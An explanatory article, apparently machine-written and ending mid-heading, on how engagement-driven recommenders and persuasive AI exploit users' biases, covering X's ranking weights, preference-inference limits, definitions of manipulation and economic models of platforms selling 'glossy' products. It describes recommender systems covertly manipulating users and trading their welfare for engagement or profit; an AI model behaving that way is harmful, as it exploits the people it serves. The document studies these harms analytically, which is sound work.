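# How recommenders and persuasive AI exploit human irrationality, and what it costs users

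## How recommenders learn from behaviour, and what counts as exploiting a weakness

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items for a particular user, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook, products on a shop's page or advertisements beside a news article. Most large recommenders are designed to increase *engagement*, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Companies train the software to predict how a user will respond to each item and to show the items with the best predicted response first.

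Recommenders that learn from clicks serve users well as long as users click on things that are good for them. But people also choose badly, often making the same mistake repeatedly, and the recommender counts those clicks as much as any others. A company can therefore profit from its users' weaknesses without anyone there planning it. It is difficult to find out how often this happens and how much it harms users, partly because the company's records show what people did but not why.

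### The recommender's loop

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. The description that X (2026) released in May shows how the feed comes together, and with the user's response added it forms a loop:

1. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a record of what the user has recently liked, answered or shared. It also collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
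2. A model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. X's description lists fifteen possible responses, each with its own probability. Liking, replying and lingering are among them, and so are muting, blocking and reporting.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by the total. Responses such as blocking carry negative weights.
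4. The user scrolls, and the system observes what the user does.
5. Those actions update the user's record, and the next round of predictions starts from there.

The third step is a weighted sum, score = Σ weight × P(action). Twitter's earlier formula had the same form. It was the first that any major social media platform had published, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

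How a recommender ranks posts depends heavily on the weight it gives each kind of response. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working values to the public code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. In a made-up example, a museum's picture of a painting has a 20 per cent chance of a like from some user and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A commentator's insult has a 4 per cent chance of a like and an 8 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42. A one-in-2,000 chance that the user reports the insult lowers its score by 0.117 to 0.303, which is still about twice the museum's.

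Rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking at all, and people reply to posts less often than they like them. Weighting a reply ten times as heavily as a like therefore doesn't mean that X values it ten times as much. The weights also change. After a release late in 2026, Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and found new labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's note on the labels, predicted replies to such a post no longer add to its score, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was in use.

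A recommender chooses which posts a user sees, so it influences the behaviour it learns from. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this can amplify small early differences, and cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people judged songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and a song's popularity varied widely between runs with identical settings. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, was a poor predictor of its success.

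MusicLab showed everyone in a run the same ranking. Personalised rankings raise three further concerns. A filter bubble forms when a system narrows the range of content or views it shows a user. In an echo chamber, a person keeps having their existing views or tastes reinforced. Epistemic fragmentation occurs when each person sees personalised content and cannot know what others see.

### What people choose, what they say and what is good for them

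A person's *revealed preferences* are what an observer infers they want from their choices, and their *stated preferences* are what they say they want when asked. Recommenders once relied more on stated preferences. Netflix based its prize contest on customers' ratings of DVDs, but according to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), the company found revealed preferences more useful for its business and switched to measuring engagement, then to whether customers kept subscribing. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that much of the industry gave up on ratings because they predicted users' behaviour less well. Past behaviour was bound to predict future behaviour better than ratings did, so this comparison doesn't show whether revealed or stated preferences are the better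 guide to what people want.

People do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Their choices also shift with details that should not matter, such as which option is already ticked on a form.

*Welfare* means how well off a person is by their own considered preferences, counting what else they could have done with the time or money. An evening of mildly pleasant videos is therefore a loss to someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend and enjoyed that more. It is harder to define "considered". Philosophers and economists often appeal to the preferences a person would have with full information, no pressure and enough time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues object that choosing those conditions already means taking a view on which preferences should take priority, and some people feel that their true wishes emerge in heated moments,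 not calm ones. Deciding what counts as harm therefore involves a judgement, though few people would dispute it in many everyday cases, such as when someone wishes they had gone to bed.

### Some predictable errors

The irrationality that matters for recommenders is a predictable gap between what a person chooses and what would best serve their own preferences. Random slips matter less because a system cannot exploit what it cannot predict. Four tendencies recur in research on feeds and chatbots.

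*Present bias* is the tendency to give the next few minutes more weight than one will later think they deserved. A man who means to sleep at eleven watches one more episode, and at midnight he makes the same choice again. People also react strongly to threat and outrage. Someone who gets twenty kind comments on a photograph and one nasty one may spend the evening thinking about the nasty one. Lerman's explanation is that ignoring a danger can be catastrophic, so people pay more attention to negative information than to positive information and believe it more readily.

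Surface appeal works on people too. A shopper may pick the reddest tomatoes and find that they have no taste, and a headline or a video's cover picture can attract people to something equally disappointing. Most people also like agreement. An amateur novelist may show a manuscript to the friend who always praises their work and avoid the one who would find the hole in the plot.

Lerman argues that recommenders pick up these tendencies because what psychologists call fast, automatic judgement is easier to predict than slow deliberation, especially when people have too much to look at. Fast reactions are more frequent and more alike from one person to the next, so a system trained only to predict behaviour would model them better than it models deliberation. The argument is plausible, but Lerman offers it as a framework for research and does not test it.

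### Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

Studying people's behaviour more closely is not enough to tell their errors apart from their wishes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One way to model a person is with a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner is the person's way of turning those values into action, including all their biases and lapses. Applying the planner to the values gives the person's behaviour, or *policy*, π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R. This is difficult because, for any behaviour and any values, there is a planner that connects them, such as one that produces π regardless of the values it is given.

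If a woman starts a video at eleven at night and watches ten in a row, at least five explanations fit her behaviour.

| What she values | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, at each of those moments | Takes the most rewarding action every time | More videos |
| Sleep, more than the videos | Gives the next few minutes too much weight | A stop after the first video |
| The first few videos only | Carries on because she has already put in an hour | A stop after the third or fourth |
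| Nothing at all | Would act the same whatever she valued | It makes no difference |
| Not watching | Reliably picks the worst action open to her | No videos |

The first account and the last two are versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. Nothing in her viewing history rules out the last two, even though nobody believes them. An eleventh video would not rule them out either, because the proof holds even if the observer knows exactly how she would act in every situation.

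Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simple explanations favours the wrong pairs of values and planner. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. The degenerate pairs are among the shortest, because a few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of them. A realistic account of a person, with particular tastes and biases, needs a longer program. Reversing both the values and the planner in that account also gives an opposite account of about the same length. This argument is less conclusive than the proof about behaviour alone, because program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed rule for which languages are reasonable.

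This kind of ambiguity would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the proof's authors, considers two theories that make identical predictions, so no data can ever separate them and a physicist can use either. The ambiguity is also harmless for a recommender that only has to predict the eleventh click, but it matters for one meant to serve the woman, as the right-hand column shows. Armstrong and Mindermann add that without some assumption about how she errs, whatever the system does, some values consistent with her behaviour would make it fall short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

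An extra premise, which the paper calls a *normative assumption*, breaks the tie. It specifies how to interpret behaviour and cannot be derived from the behaviour itself. For example, the observer could assume that what the woman says at breakfast counts for more than what she does at one in the morning. People make such assumptions about each other constantly, and often agree on who is acting against their own interests. Software that infers preferences also relies on such assumptions, sometimes poor ones. A common one is that people pick better options more often and err only at random. Under that assumption, watching ten videos in a row is strong evidence that the woman loves the videos, which is the wrong conclusion if she is present-biased.

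Given this result, a study can detect exploitation only by assuming that a particular kind of evidence, such as a survey answer or a choice made in advance, reliably shows what a person wants. A critic may fairly question that assumption.

### Personalisation, persuasion, exploitation and manipulation

*Personalisation* means only fitting items to a user, such as showing recipes to a keen cook. *Persuasion* means trying to change someone's mind, generally with their knowledge. *Exploitation* means gaining from a person's irrationality without offering matching value. It can happen openly, as when shops put sweets next to the till to encourage impulse buying. *Manipulation* means influencing a person by bypassing or misleading their judgement, usually covertly. It can be done without lying, for example by telling someone about real, recent plane crashes to stop them from flying.

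Scholars have not agreed on an exact definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers check for this by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the user's state of mind. Longer time horizons create more of these paths, because a long series of recommendations might make someone an addict even though no single one can. Some definitions of manipulation require that the manipulator benefit. But a system may lack the data to learn a manipulation that would raise its reward, and a badly trained one may manipulate people even when this doesn't raise its reward.

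*Intent* is a harder criterion to apply, because it is unclear what the word means for software. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system that can be understood as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this takes no responsibility away from the designers. They discuss a definition of manipulation by Susser and colleagues that requires intent. Baron holds that a human manipulator need only intend the goal and be reckless about the means, and Kenton and colleagues, writing on language models, leave intent out. Applying a definition that includes intent requires measuring it, and no accepted method exists. But without intent in the definition, a harmful recommendation that a system tried once at random would count as manipulation.

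There is more agreement on *covertness*, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably essential to manipulation. In their scheme, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That seems too neat, because coercion usually means taking away someone's other options. Someone who knows that autoplay exists to keep them watching, resents it and watches anyway still has other options, so "exploited" describes them better. It is also unclear what has to stay hidden. Most users of X know that software ranks their feed, but very few could name the weight it gives a reply.

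Definitions of manipulation disagree most openly about *harm*. A form that registers people as organ donors unless they object works through inertia, and many would call it beneficial. Others see harm in any influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, and whether manipulation is bad in itself is a separate dispute. Measuring harm requires comparing the person with how they would have been otherwise, which for a recommender might mean with a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that orders maths exercises to improve a pupil's understanding, even if the pupil had asked for it.

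Angry posts show how useful the axes are in practice. Bonk (2026) reported a recent example in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. A formula that rewards predicted replies creates the incentive, and few users can see it at work. Carroll and colleagues consider it plausible that recommenders have learned to detect anger and sensational wording and rank such posts higher, and they note that companies have had to demote these posts manually. They also acknowledge that part of the spread probably comes from the network itself and from supply and demand, since some people write angry posts and others want to read them.

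## Two models of a system that knows its users' weaknesses

A viewing history cannot show which of a person's choices were errors. Researchers can get around this by building a model in which they specify a user's tastes and weaknesses in advance, then working out what a company gains from knowing each. Gorman and Armstrong did this for a video recommender and concluded that it is more dangerous for software to learn people's irrationalities than their values. Four researchers who modelled an online shop were less gloomy. They concluded that knowing how customers are fooled can lead a company to protect them or to cheat them, depending on how long they stay fooled.

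### A recommender that learns which tricks work

In Gorman and Armstrong's model, a system offers a user one video a day from 1,000 randomly generated videos. Each video has ten features, scored from 0 to 1. Five concern what people enjoy, such as genre, storyline and characters. The other five are tricks that keep people watching, such as cliff-hangers. The user has ten matching numbers, five for tastes and five for susceptibility to the tricks. A system "knows" one of these numbers if its programmers supply the number or the system can work it out from what the user watches.

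Two distances describe how well a video fits. ΔR² is the sum of the squared differences between the video's five taste scores and the user's, and Δp² is the same sum for the five tricks. The user enjoys videos with a small ΔR² and finds it hard to stop watching videos with a small Δp². The probability of watching to the end is

P(finish) = exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

A better trick therefore works exactly as well as a better match to the user's tastes, but the user's benefit depends only on the match. Watching a video is worth 10 − 100ΔR² to the user, and any other use of the time is worth 0, so they are better off watching only if ΔR² is below 0.1.

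Suppose one day's batch includes a documentary about bridges, which suits the user well but has no tricks that work on them, and an episode of a dull serial that ends on a cliff-hanger.

| Video | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance that the user finishes it | Worth to the user if finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bridges | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +5 |
| B: serial | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | −20 |

A system that earns a point for every finished video picks B. The user then loses about 14 on average, whereas they would have gained about 3 with A.

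Gorman and Armstrong ran five systems on 150 simulated users. Four are designed to get users to finish videos, and differ only in the information they start with: nothing, the user's tastes, the user's susceptibilities, or both. They estimate whatever they aren't given. Each day, the system generates a thousand imaginary users and gives more weight to those who fit the real user's record of finished and unfinished videos. It then picks the video that this weighted group is most likely to finish. The fifth system, which the paper calls *aligned*, always offers the video closest to the user's tastes.

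The system with full knowledge of its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, and their average reward was about −2.4 a day. Users of the aligned system finished only 46 per cent, but their average reward was about 3 a day. The system that started with no knowledge had a completion rate below 40 per cent at first, which then rose. As the symmetrical formula implies, information about tastes alone was as useful for getting videos finished as information about susceptibilities alone, but the effects on users differed. The system that started with tastes offered better-suited videos at first and worse ones as it learned which tricks worked. The one that started with susceptibilities did the most harm at first and less later. Every system except the aligned one left users worse off than if they had watched nothing.

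The harm per video is quite small. A 77 per cent completion rate implies a total distance of about 0.26. If tastes and tricks each account for half of that, ΔR² is about 0.13, just past the break-even point of 0.1, and a finished video leaves the user about 3 worse off. Multiplying by 0.77 gives roughly the reported average, if an unfinished video counts as 0. The full-knowledge system is therefore mostly offering mediocre videos that the user finds hard to resist, and Video B is an extreme example.

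### Whether the knowledge or the goal does the harm

Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system that knows only what people value has to offer them a decent trade to achieve its goal, while one that knows only their weaknesses has to exploit those weaknesses. The early days of the simulation support this. But the four systems that pursue finished videos become more alike as they learn, and all of them approach the −2.4 of the system with full knowledge. Their initial knowledge affects how much harm they do while learning, but not the result they approach.

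The lasting difference is that the aligned system has a different goal from the other four. Telling it about the user's susceptibilities would not make it switch to the serial. Its completion rate is low because it ignores the tricks, so its videos hold the user's attention only by luck. Better information might even help, because the system could then choose a video that the user would both enjoy and finish. The simulation therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's, that knowledge of users' weaknesses is dangerous when exploiting them serves the system's goal.

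Keeping that knowledge from such a system would also be hard, because it learns from every video the user finishes or abandons. In one variant, each refusal reveals one of the user's ten numbers. That system starts out no better than the one given none of them, but soon performs almost as well as the one given all ten.

Whether the full-knowledge system harms users, and by how much, depends on the 10 in the reward formula, a number Gorman and Armstrong chose. It sets how good a video must be to beat the user's other options. Raising it to 20 would describe a user with worse alternatives. Every finished video would then be worth 10 more, which would lift the full-knowledge system's average from −2.4 to about +5 and the aligned system's from +3 to about +8. Above roughly 27, the full-knowledge system, which maximises finished videos, would serve the user better than the aligned one, whose excellent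 suggestions the user abandons more than half the time. So whether engagement systems leave people worse off than no system at all depends on what people would otherwise be doing, which a simulation can't settle.

Unlike real users, who sometimes cancel, the simulated users also cannot leave. They return every day to a service that makes them worse off by 2.4 a day on average, and bad videos never make them less willing to try the next one. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that aiming to get a single video finished suits neither the users nor the parent company, which would care more about keeping customers. They think that serving people's true preferences is in a company's long-term interest. That is too optimistic for a service whose users keep returning against their better judgement, which is the kind of service the model fits best.

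Some of the model's other simplifications probably make it understate the harm. It treats being tricked as neutral in itself, so the only harm it counts is a poorly matched video. Gorman and Armstrong write that exploitation can also do harm through epistemic fragmentation, preference amplification (the strengthening of a taste by repeated recommendation) and distortion of what people want, but the formula includes none of these. It also leaves out the possibility that people mind knowing or suspecting that a system is exploiting them, and try to avoid it. The paper's closest thing to real-world evidence is a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, where some clicks came from people who could not find what they were looking for.

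Gorman and Armstrong recommend that software learn human values from examples that people have labelled as values, instead of first learning people's biases and then inferring their values from behaviour. Other researchers want software to learn more about people's lapses. *The Inversion Problem*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that algorithms should infer people's mental states, not just predict their behaviour. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) similarly call for design that draws on psychology in *Human bias in algorithm design*.

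The disagreement is partly about who uses knowledge of people's weaknesses. A recommender meant to serve a tired user needs some idea of how tiredness affects their choices, unless it can ask them, and people's answers aren't fully reliable either. If the recommender is built to maximise viewing time instead, it will use the same information to detect when they are tired.

### Products that look better than they are

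Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, built a model in which customers do learn from bad experiences. A platform offers a user one of several products at a time, along with a price. Each product is either good, and worth 1 to the user, or bad, and worth 0. The user cannot tell which at first, and finds out only by using the product and seeing whether it disappoints:

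- A good product never disappoints.
- An ordinary bad product disappoints sooner or later, at an average rate γ, and one disappointment is enough to reveal that it is bad.
- A *glossy* product is a bad one whose faults don't show yet. The gloss wears off at an average rate ρ, and from then on the product disappoints like any other bad one.

The paper's examples of gloss include attractive features and hidden or delayed costs. They also include mobile games such as *Candy Crush* and *FarmVille*, which draw people in with sophisticated graphics and often let them win early.

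The user reasons carefully and knows that some bad products are glossy. Let μ be the user's estimate of the chance that a product is good, λ the chance that a bad product is glossy, and γ the rate at which ordinary bad products fail. While the user keeps buying the product and nothing goes wrong, μ rises at the rate μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ. A month without trouble is more reassuring if the user was very unsure to begin with, or if ordinary bad products fail quickly. It is less reassuring if bad products are often glossy, since gloss would also explain the lack of trouble.

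The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it charges μ, the most the user is willing to pay. Someone who thinks a product has a 60 per cent chance of being good pays 0.60 for it. Users therefore expect to break even on every purchase, and as long as the platform knows no more than they do, they are right on average. In that case, the platform offers the product they think most promising until it disappoints, and then the next most promising.

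Then the platform acquires data on the behaviour of similar people, which show which products are glossy for this user. Only bad products are glossy, so the platform now knows that those products are worthless. It can still charge μ for them, because the user's opinion has not changed. The only irrationality of users in the model is that they do not realise the platform has this information, so they read nothing into what it offers. If they did realise, they could treat any offer other than the most promising product as a trick, and the platform could not use its information.

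The platform's income depends on the user's confidence. The price climbs as long as a product does not disappoint, but once it does, the platform has to start again with another product, usually at a lower price. The platform therefore prefers products that will go a long time without disappointing anyone over worthless ones.

If gloss lasts, the platform can profit by steering the user towards a glossy product, even though it knows the product is bad. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the *manipulation effect*. If gloss fades quickly, the product will soon disappoint the user, so the platform steers the user towards something more likely to be good. They call this the *helpfulness effect*. They prove that the platform's information always raises its own profits. It also raises the user's welfare when gloss fades fast enough, and lowers it when gloss lasts long enough. The proofs don't cover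 the cases in between.

### A year with two games

Suppose a platform sells two puzzle games by the month, and the user thinks each has an even chance of being good. Half of bad games, and no good ones, start out glossy. Game G is glossy, so the platform knows it is bad. Game N is not glossy, which raises the platform's estimate that it is good to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67. A bad game without gloss takes a month on average to disappoint, and a good game is worth 1 a month.

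The table gives average totals over twelve months, calculated from the paper's formulas without discounting later months. If the first game disappoints, the platform moves the user to the other game.

| | Gloss never fades | Gloss fades at once |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's income if it offers G first | 7.81 | 7.80 |
| Platform's income if it offers N first | 7.78 | 8.00 |
| User's net gain if the platform offers G first | −7.81 | −0.46 |
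| User's net gain if the platform offers N first | +0.22 | 0.00 |

If gloss never fades, the platform offers G, a game that is worth nothing to the user. The user pays 0.50 a month at first, grows more confident as nothing goes wrong, and pays about 0.67 a month by the end of the year. If gloss fades at once, the platform earns more by offering N, which is also better for the user.

In the left-hand column, choosing G earns the platform 0.03 more over the year, because it avoids the risk of having to start again at 0.50, while the user loses about 8. A very small penalty for knowingly selling a bad game would reverse the platform's choice. A right to a refund would not, because this user never finds out that there is anything to complain about.

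Permanent gloss is an extreme case, and the platform's advantage from G is so small that a modest rate of fading could remove it. The example suggests that if a platform gains from selling duds, its profits would be a poor guide to how much its users lose, but it does not show that platforms commonly gain this way.

Adding more games can make the user worse off, whereas in standard economic theory a wider choice is good for the consumer. Each game in this example has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so the chance that a catalogue contains at least one glossy game is 44 per cent with two games, 76 per cent with five and 94 per cent with ten. If gloss lasts, the platform needs only one glossy game, because it can go on selling it indefinitely. An extra game without gloss gives the user a fallback if the others disappoint, but this matters less as the catalogue grows. Acemoglu and colleagues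 prove that an additional product lowers the user's expected welfare if gloss lasts, if the user's initial opinions of the products are all close to even odds, and if the platform already has enough products.

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), the longer working paper that preceded the article, adds that the main results hold if the platform makes some errors in identifying gloss, or if it can also estimate a product's true quality. But the model has only one platform, and no users who see through the manipulation. The paper leaves open whether manipulation would last once people got used to what platforms know, and says much research is needed to document and quantify it. The mobile games illustrate gloss, but they don't show how long it lasts, which determines whether the user gains or loses.

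### What the two models assume

| | Gorman and Armstrong | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The user's weakness | Susceptibility to five kinds of trick | Not realising that the platform can recognise gloss |
| What the company's system pursues | Finished videos | Income from sales |
| Source of its knowledge | This user's viewing, or numbers supplied at the start | Data on similar people |
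| What the user learns | Nothing | Whether a product disappoints, but nothing from the platform's offers |
| Cost to the company of a bad recommendation | None, if the user finishes the video | A lower price after the user finds out |

The last row explains most of the difference between their conclusions. In the video model, a bad recommendation today has no effect on tomorrow's viewing, so a system that optimizes for finished videos gains nothing by protecting the user. In the shop, a disappointed customer is worth less to the platform, and when disappointment comes quickly, this is enough to keep the platform honest. If Gorman and Armstrong's users became a little less willing to watch after every bad video, their systems would face similar pressure.

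The shop model would also predict more harm if its users were less careful. They learn as well as anyone could from their own experience, and they never buy a product that has already let them down. The man who means to sleep at eleven knows from many bad mornings that one more episode will leave him tired, but he watches it anyway. Shortening the life of the gloss wouldn't help him, because he isn't mistaken about the product.

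### When knowing a weakness lowers welfare

Economic studies of similar problems in other markets help show which assumptions matter. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) compares a bank that knows its customers' preferences with one that knows their mistakes. In the paper's example, some customers overdraw their accounts by $2 more than others at any given fee. The bank cannot tell who they are, so it charges everyone the same overdraft fee.

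Suppose first that a quarter of customers overdraw more because they value the convenience. The bank charges everyone 50 cents for each dollar overdrawn, which discourages some useful overdrafts. If it learns who these customers are, it drops the overdraft fee to zero and charges them more for the account itself. These customers are worse off, but total welfare rises because the fee no longer discourages useful overdrafts.

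Now suppose the same customers overdraw more by accident, perhaps because they mistime their bills. Because they don't expect to overdraw so much, they won't pay extra for the account, and the bank can profit from their mistakes only through the overdraft fee. When it learns who they are, it raises their fee from 50 cents to $2 for each dollar overdrawn. Each of them loses $4 instead of $1, and average welfare across all customers falls from $4.88 to $4.50.

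This supports Gorman and Armstrong's contrast between knowing values and knowing weaknesses, because the same profit-seeking bank does more good with the first kind of information and more harm with the second. Competition does not solve the problem, because customers do not foresee these charges and so don't shop around to avoid them. In a competitive market, banks also use the income from customers' mistakes to make accounts cheaper for everyone, and careful customers lose that subsidy once banks can tell them apart from customers who make mistakes.

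Even so, knowing who makes mistakes does not always lower total welfare. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of mobile phone plans with a high charge for extra minutes. Careful customers avoid the charge by giving up calls that would have cost the company nothing to provide. If the company knows exactly who is careful, it has no reason to threaten them with the charge, so they make the calls. Total welfare rises to its maximum, although the careless customers still pay. In another example, a car dealer sells useless extras, such as rust proofing, to anyone who will accept them. Knowing in advance who will accept doesn't change welfare, because the dealer would have offered the same extras anyway. The information does not make everyone better off in any of these markets, since the customers who make mistakes never gain.

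*Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) models people who know their own weakness. Data help companies find people who want a product, but also help sellers of temptations find people who cannot resist. The platform cannot promise to share the data with one group of sellers and not the other. Sharing everyone's data produces the highest total welfare when self-control problems are mild. Sharing none is best when they are severe, and letting people choose is best in between.

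Refusing to share data gives people only limited protection, because companies can use other people's data to draw conclusions about them. When Liu and colleagues fitted the model to figures on online sales and advertising costs, it had several possible outcomes. Total welfare was 16.6 per cent higher in the outcome where everyone shared their data than in the one with the least sharing, but the gap between people with strong and weak self-control was 11.3 per cent wider. Average welfare can therefore rise while people with weak self-control lose out, an effect that cannot be seen by looking at a single simulated viewer or a single shopper.

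The effect of manipulation also depends on who controls it. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models persuasion so precise that it can raise any person's willingness to pay by any amount, at a cost. In the main example, buyers value a product at anywhere from 0 to 1, and a monopolist charges 0.50 without persuasion. If the persuasion serves the seller, the price rises to about 0.82, because the seller can persuade people to pay that price who would otherwise not buy. If it serves buyers as a group, the price falls to about 0.27. Whoever runs it persuades people who value the product at slightly less than 0.27 to buy, which creates enough extra demand at that price for the seller to prefer it to a higher one.

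Most buyers gain from this, judged by what the product was worth to them before the persuasion. But those who receive the persuasion pay more than the product is worth to them, so even benevolent manipulation works here by getting some people to act against their own interests. Dai and Koh find that banning or taxing targeted advertising could reduce the harm but, unlike well-designed limits, could not make consumers better off than they would be with no advertising. In *Algorithmic Harm*, a June 2026 reply to critics of their book on the subject, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) argue that personalisation is the main source both of what consumers gain from algorithms and of the harm to those who lack information or have behavioural biases, and that forbidding it has drawbacks.

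## What people click and what they say they want: MovieLens, Twitter and X

In the models described so far, companies harm users while pursuing something else, such as finished videos or income from sales. But a company that wants only to please its users can also harm them if it judges their satisfaction by how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

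Several research teams have compared what users do with what they say they want when it comes to films, tweets and videos. The two differ, but often by less than summaries of the research suggest.

### Two selves sharing one user

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The reflective self, whose preferences they take to be the user's real ones, decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self can decide whether to leave.

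Four numbers determine how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.
- *W* is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.

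The visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves the user better off by v − W. The second lasts for as long as items keep hooking the impulsive self, which is p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

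If the value would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose a woman watches cooking clips. Each clip is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and the time she spends on it would otherwise be worth 1. At first, she loses interest after five clips on average, and none of them hooks her.

| Feed | Average clips per visit | Value of the visit to her |
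|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 5 | 5 |
| Better clips, which hold her interest for longer | 9 | 9 |
| Original quality, but half the clips hook her | 6 | 4 |
| Original quality, but four in five hook her | 9 | 1 |
| Original quality, but nine in ten hook her | 0 | 0 |

A company that records only the length of her visits cannot tell the feed worth 9 to her from the feed worth 1. If it keeps making the clips more moreish, her visits will grow from five clips to almost ten, and then she will stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove that if the company can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no net gain.

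Moreishness is not always bad, because whatever hooks people may also make an item more enjoyable. Suppose the average value of a clip rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as the share of clips that hook a user rises from none to all. The value of her visit then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when 55 per cent of clips hook her, and falls after that. Her visits keep getting longer well past that point, so the company can't tell from their length that their value is falling.

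These users can never lose on average by having the app, because the reflective self correctly foresees how long the impulsive self will stay and avoids the app if the visit isn't worth it. Gorman and Armstrong's simulated viewers, by contrast, return every day to a service that harms them. The man who means to sleep at eleven doesn't have the foresight this model assumes, since he sincerely expects to watch one episode. If users underestimate moreishness, the value of a visit can be negative and they will still come back.

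### Ratings against actions on MovieLens

In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested a change similar to Netflix's switch from ratings to behaviour. They used MovieLens, a site where people rate films and get recommendations. Between February and August 2017, 1,508 users accepted an invitation to try a new recommender and took part for at least a month. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of six systems, with about 250 users per system.

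One system predicted the star rating a user would give a film. Another predicted whether the user would take a positive action, which meant clicking for details, adding the film to a wishlist or giving it at least four stars. Three more combined these two predictions, in some cases with the film's age and popularity. The sixth was designed to get the user to return within a week.

The table compares the systems trained on ratings and on actions. A negative action was a rating of three and a half stars or less, or a click on "not interested".

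| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of pages with more films to explore | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Explore-page views with a negative action | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Every difference except the one in satisfaction is statistically significant. Training on actions doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page but more than doubled the rate of negative ones, so the ratio of positive to negative fell from 3.7 to 2.8. On the explore pages, positive actions did not differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system trained on actions engages people more but is less precise.

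Gorman and Armstrong cite the experiment as evidence that some clicks come from people who cannot find what they are looking for, but Zhao and colleagues did not record why anyone clicked. Measured satisfaction was, if anything, slightly higher with the system trained on actions. Zhao and colleagues still warn that training on actions might make people less satisfied, because it increased views of explore pages by 74 per cent and users who viewed more of these pages tended to be less satisfied. But people who are hard to please may browse more whichever system they have.

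The satisfaction survey was so small that it could have missed a moderate rise or fall in satisfaction. The researchers first invited answers with a banner, but few people used it, so they switched to a pop-up. They ended up with around 60 answers per question for each system.

The negative actions are also milder than the name suggests. About 55 per cent of all ratings during the experiment were low enough to count as negative. Someone who gives three and a half stars to a film they saw last year has not necessarily had a bad experience. Most activity on the site consists of rating films, so they may have come to the site to rate it.

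A simple blend of the two predictions kept the extra activity on the front page without significantly increasing browsing, although negative actions remained high. The system designed to bring users back did not significantly affect how often they returned. Its satisfaction score of 2.62 was the lowest of the six, though this too could be chance. This is weak evidence that replacing clicks with loyalty as the target may not be enough for a company to serve users well.

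### What Twitter's ranking added

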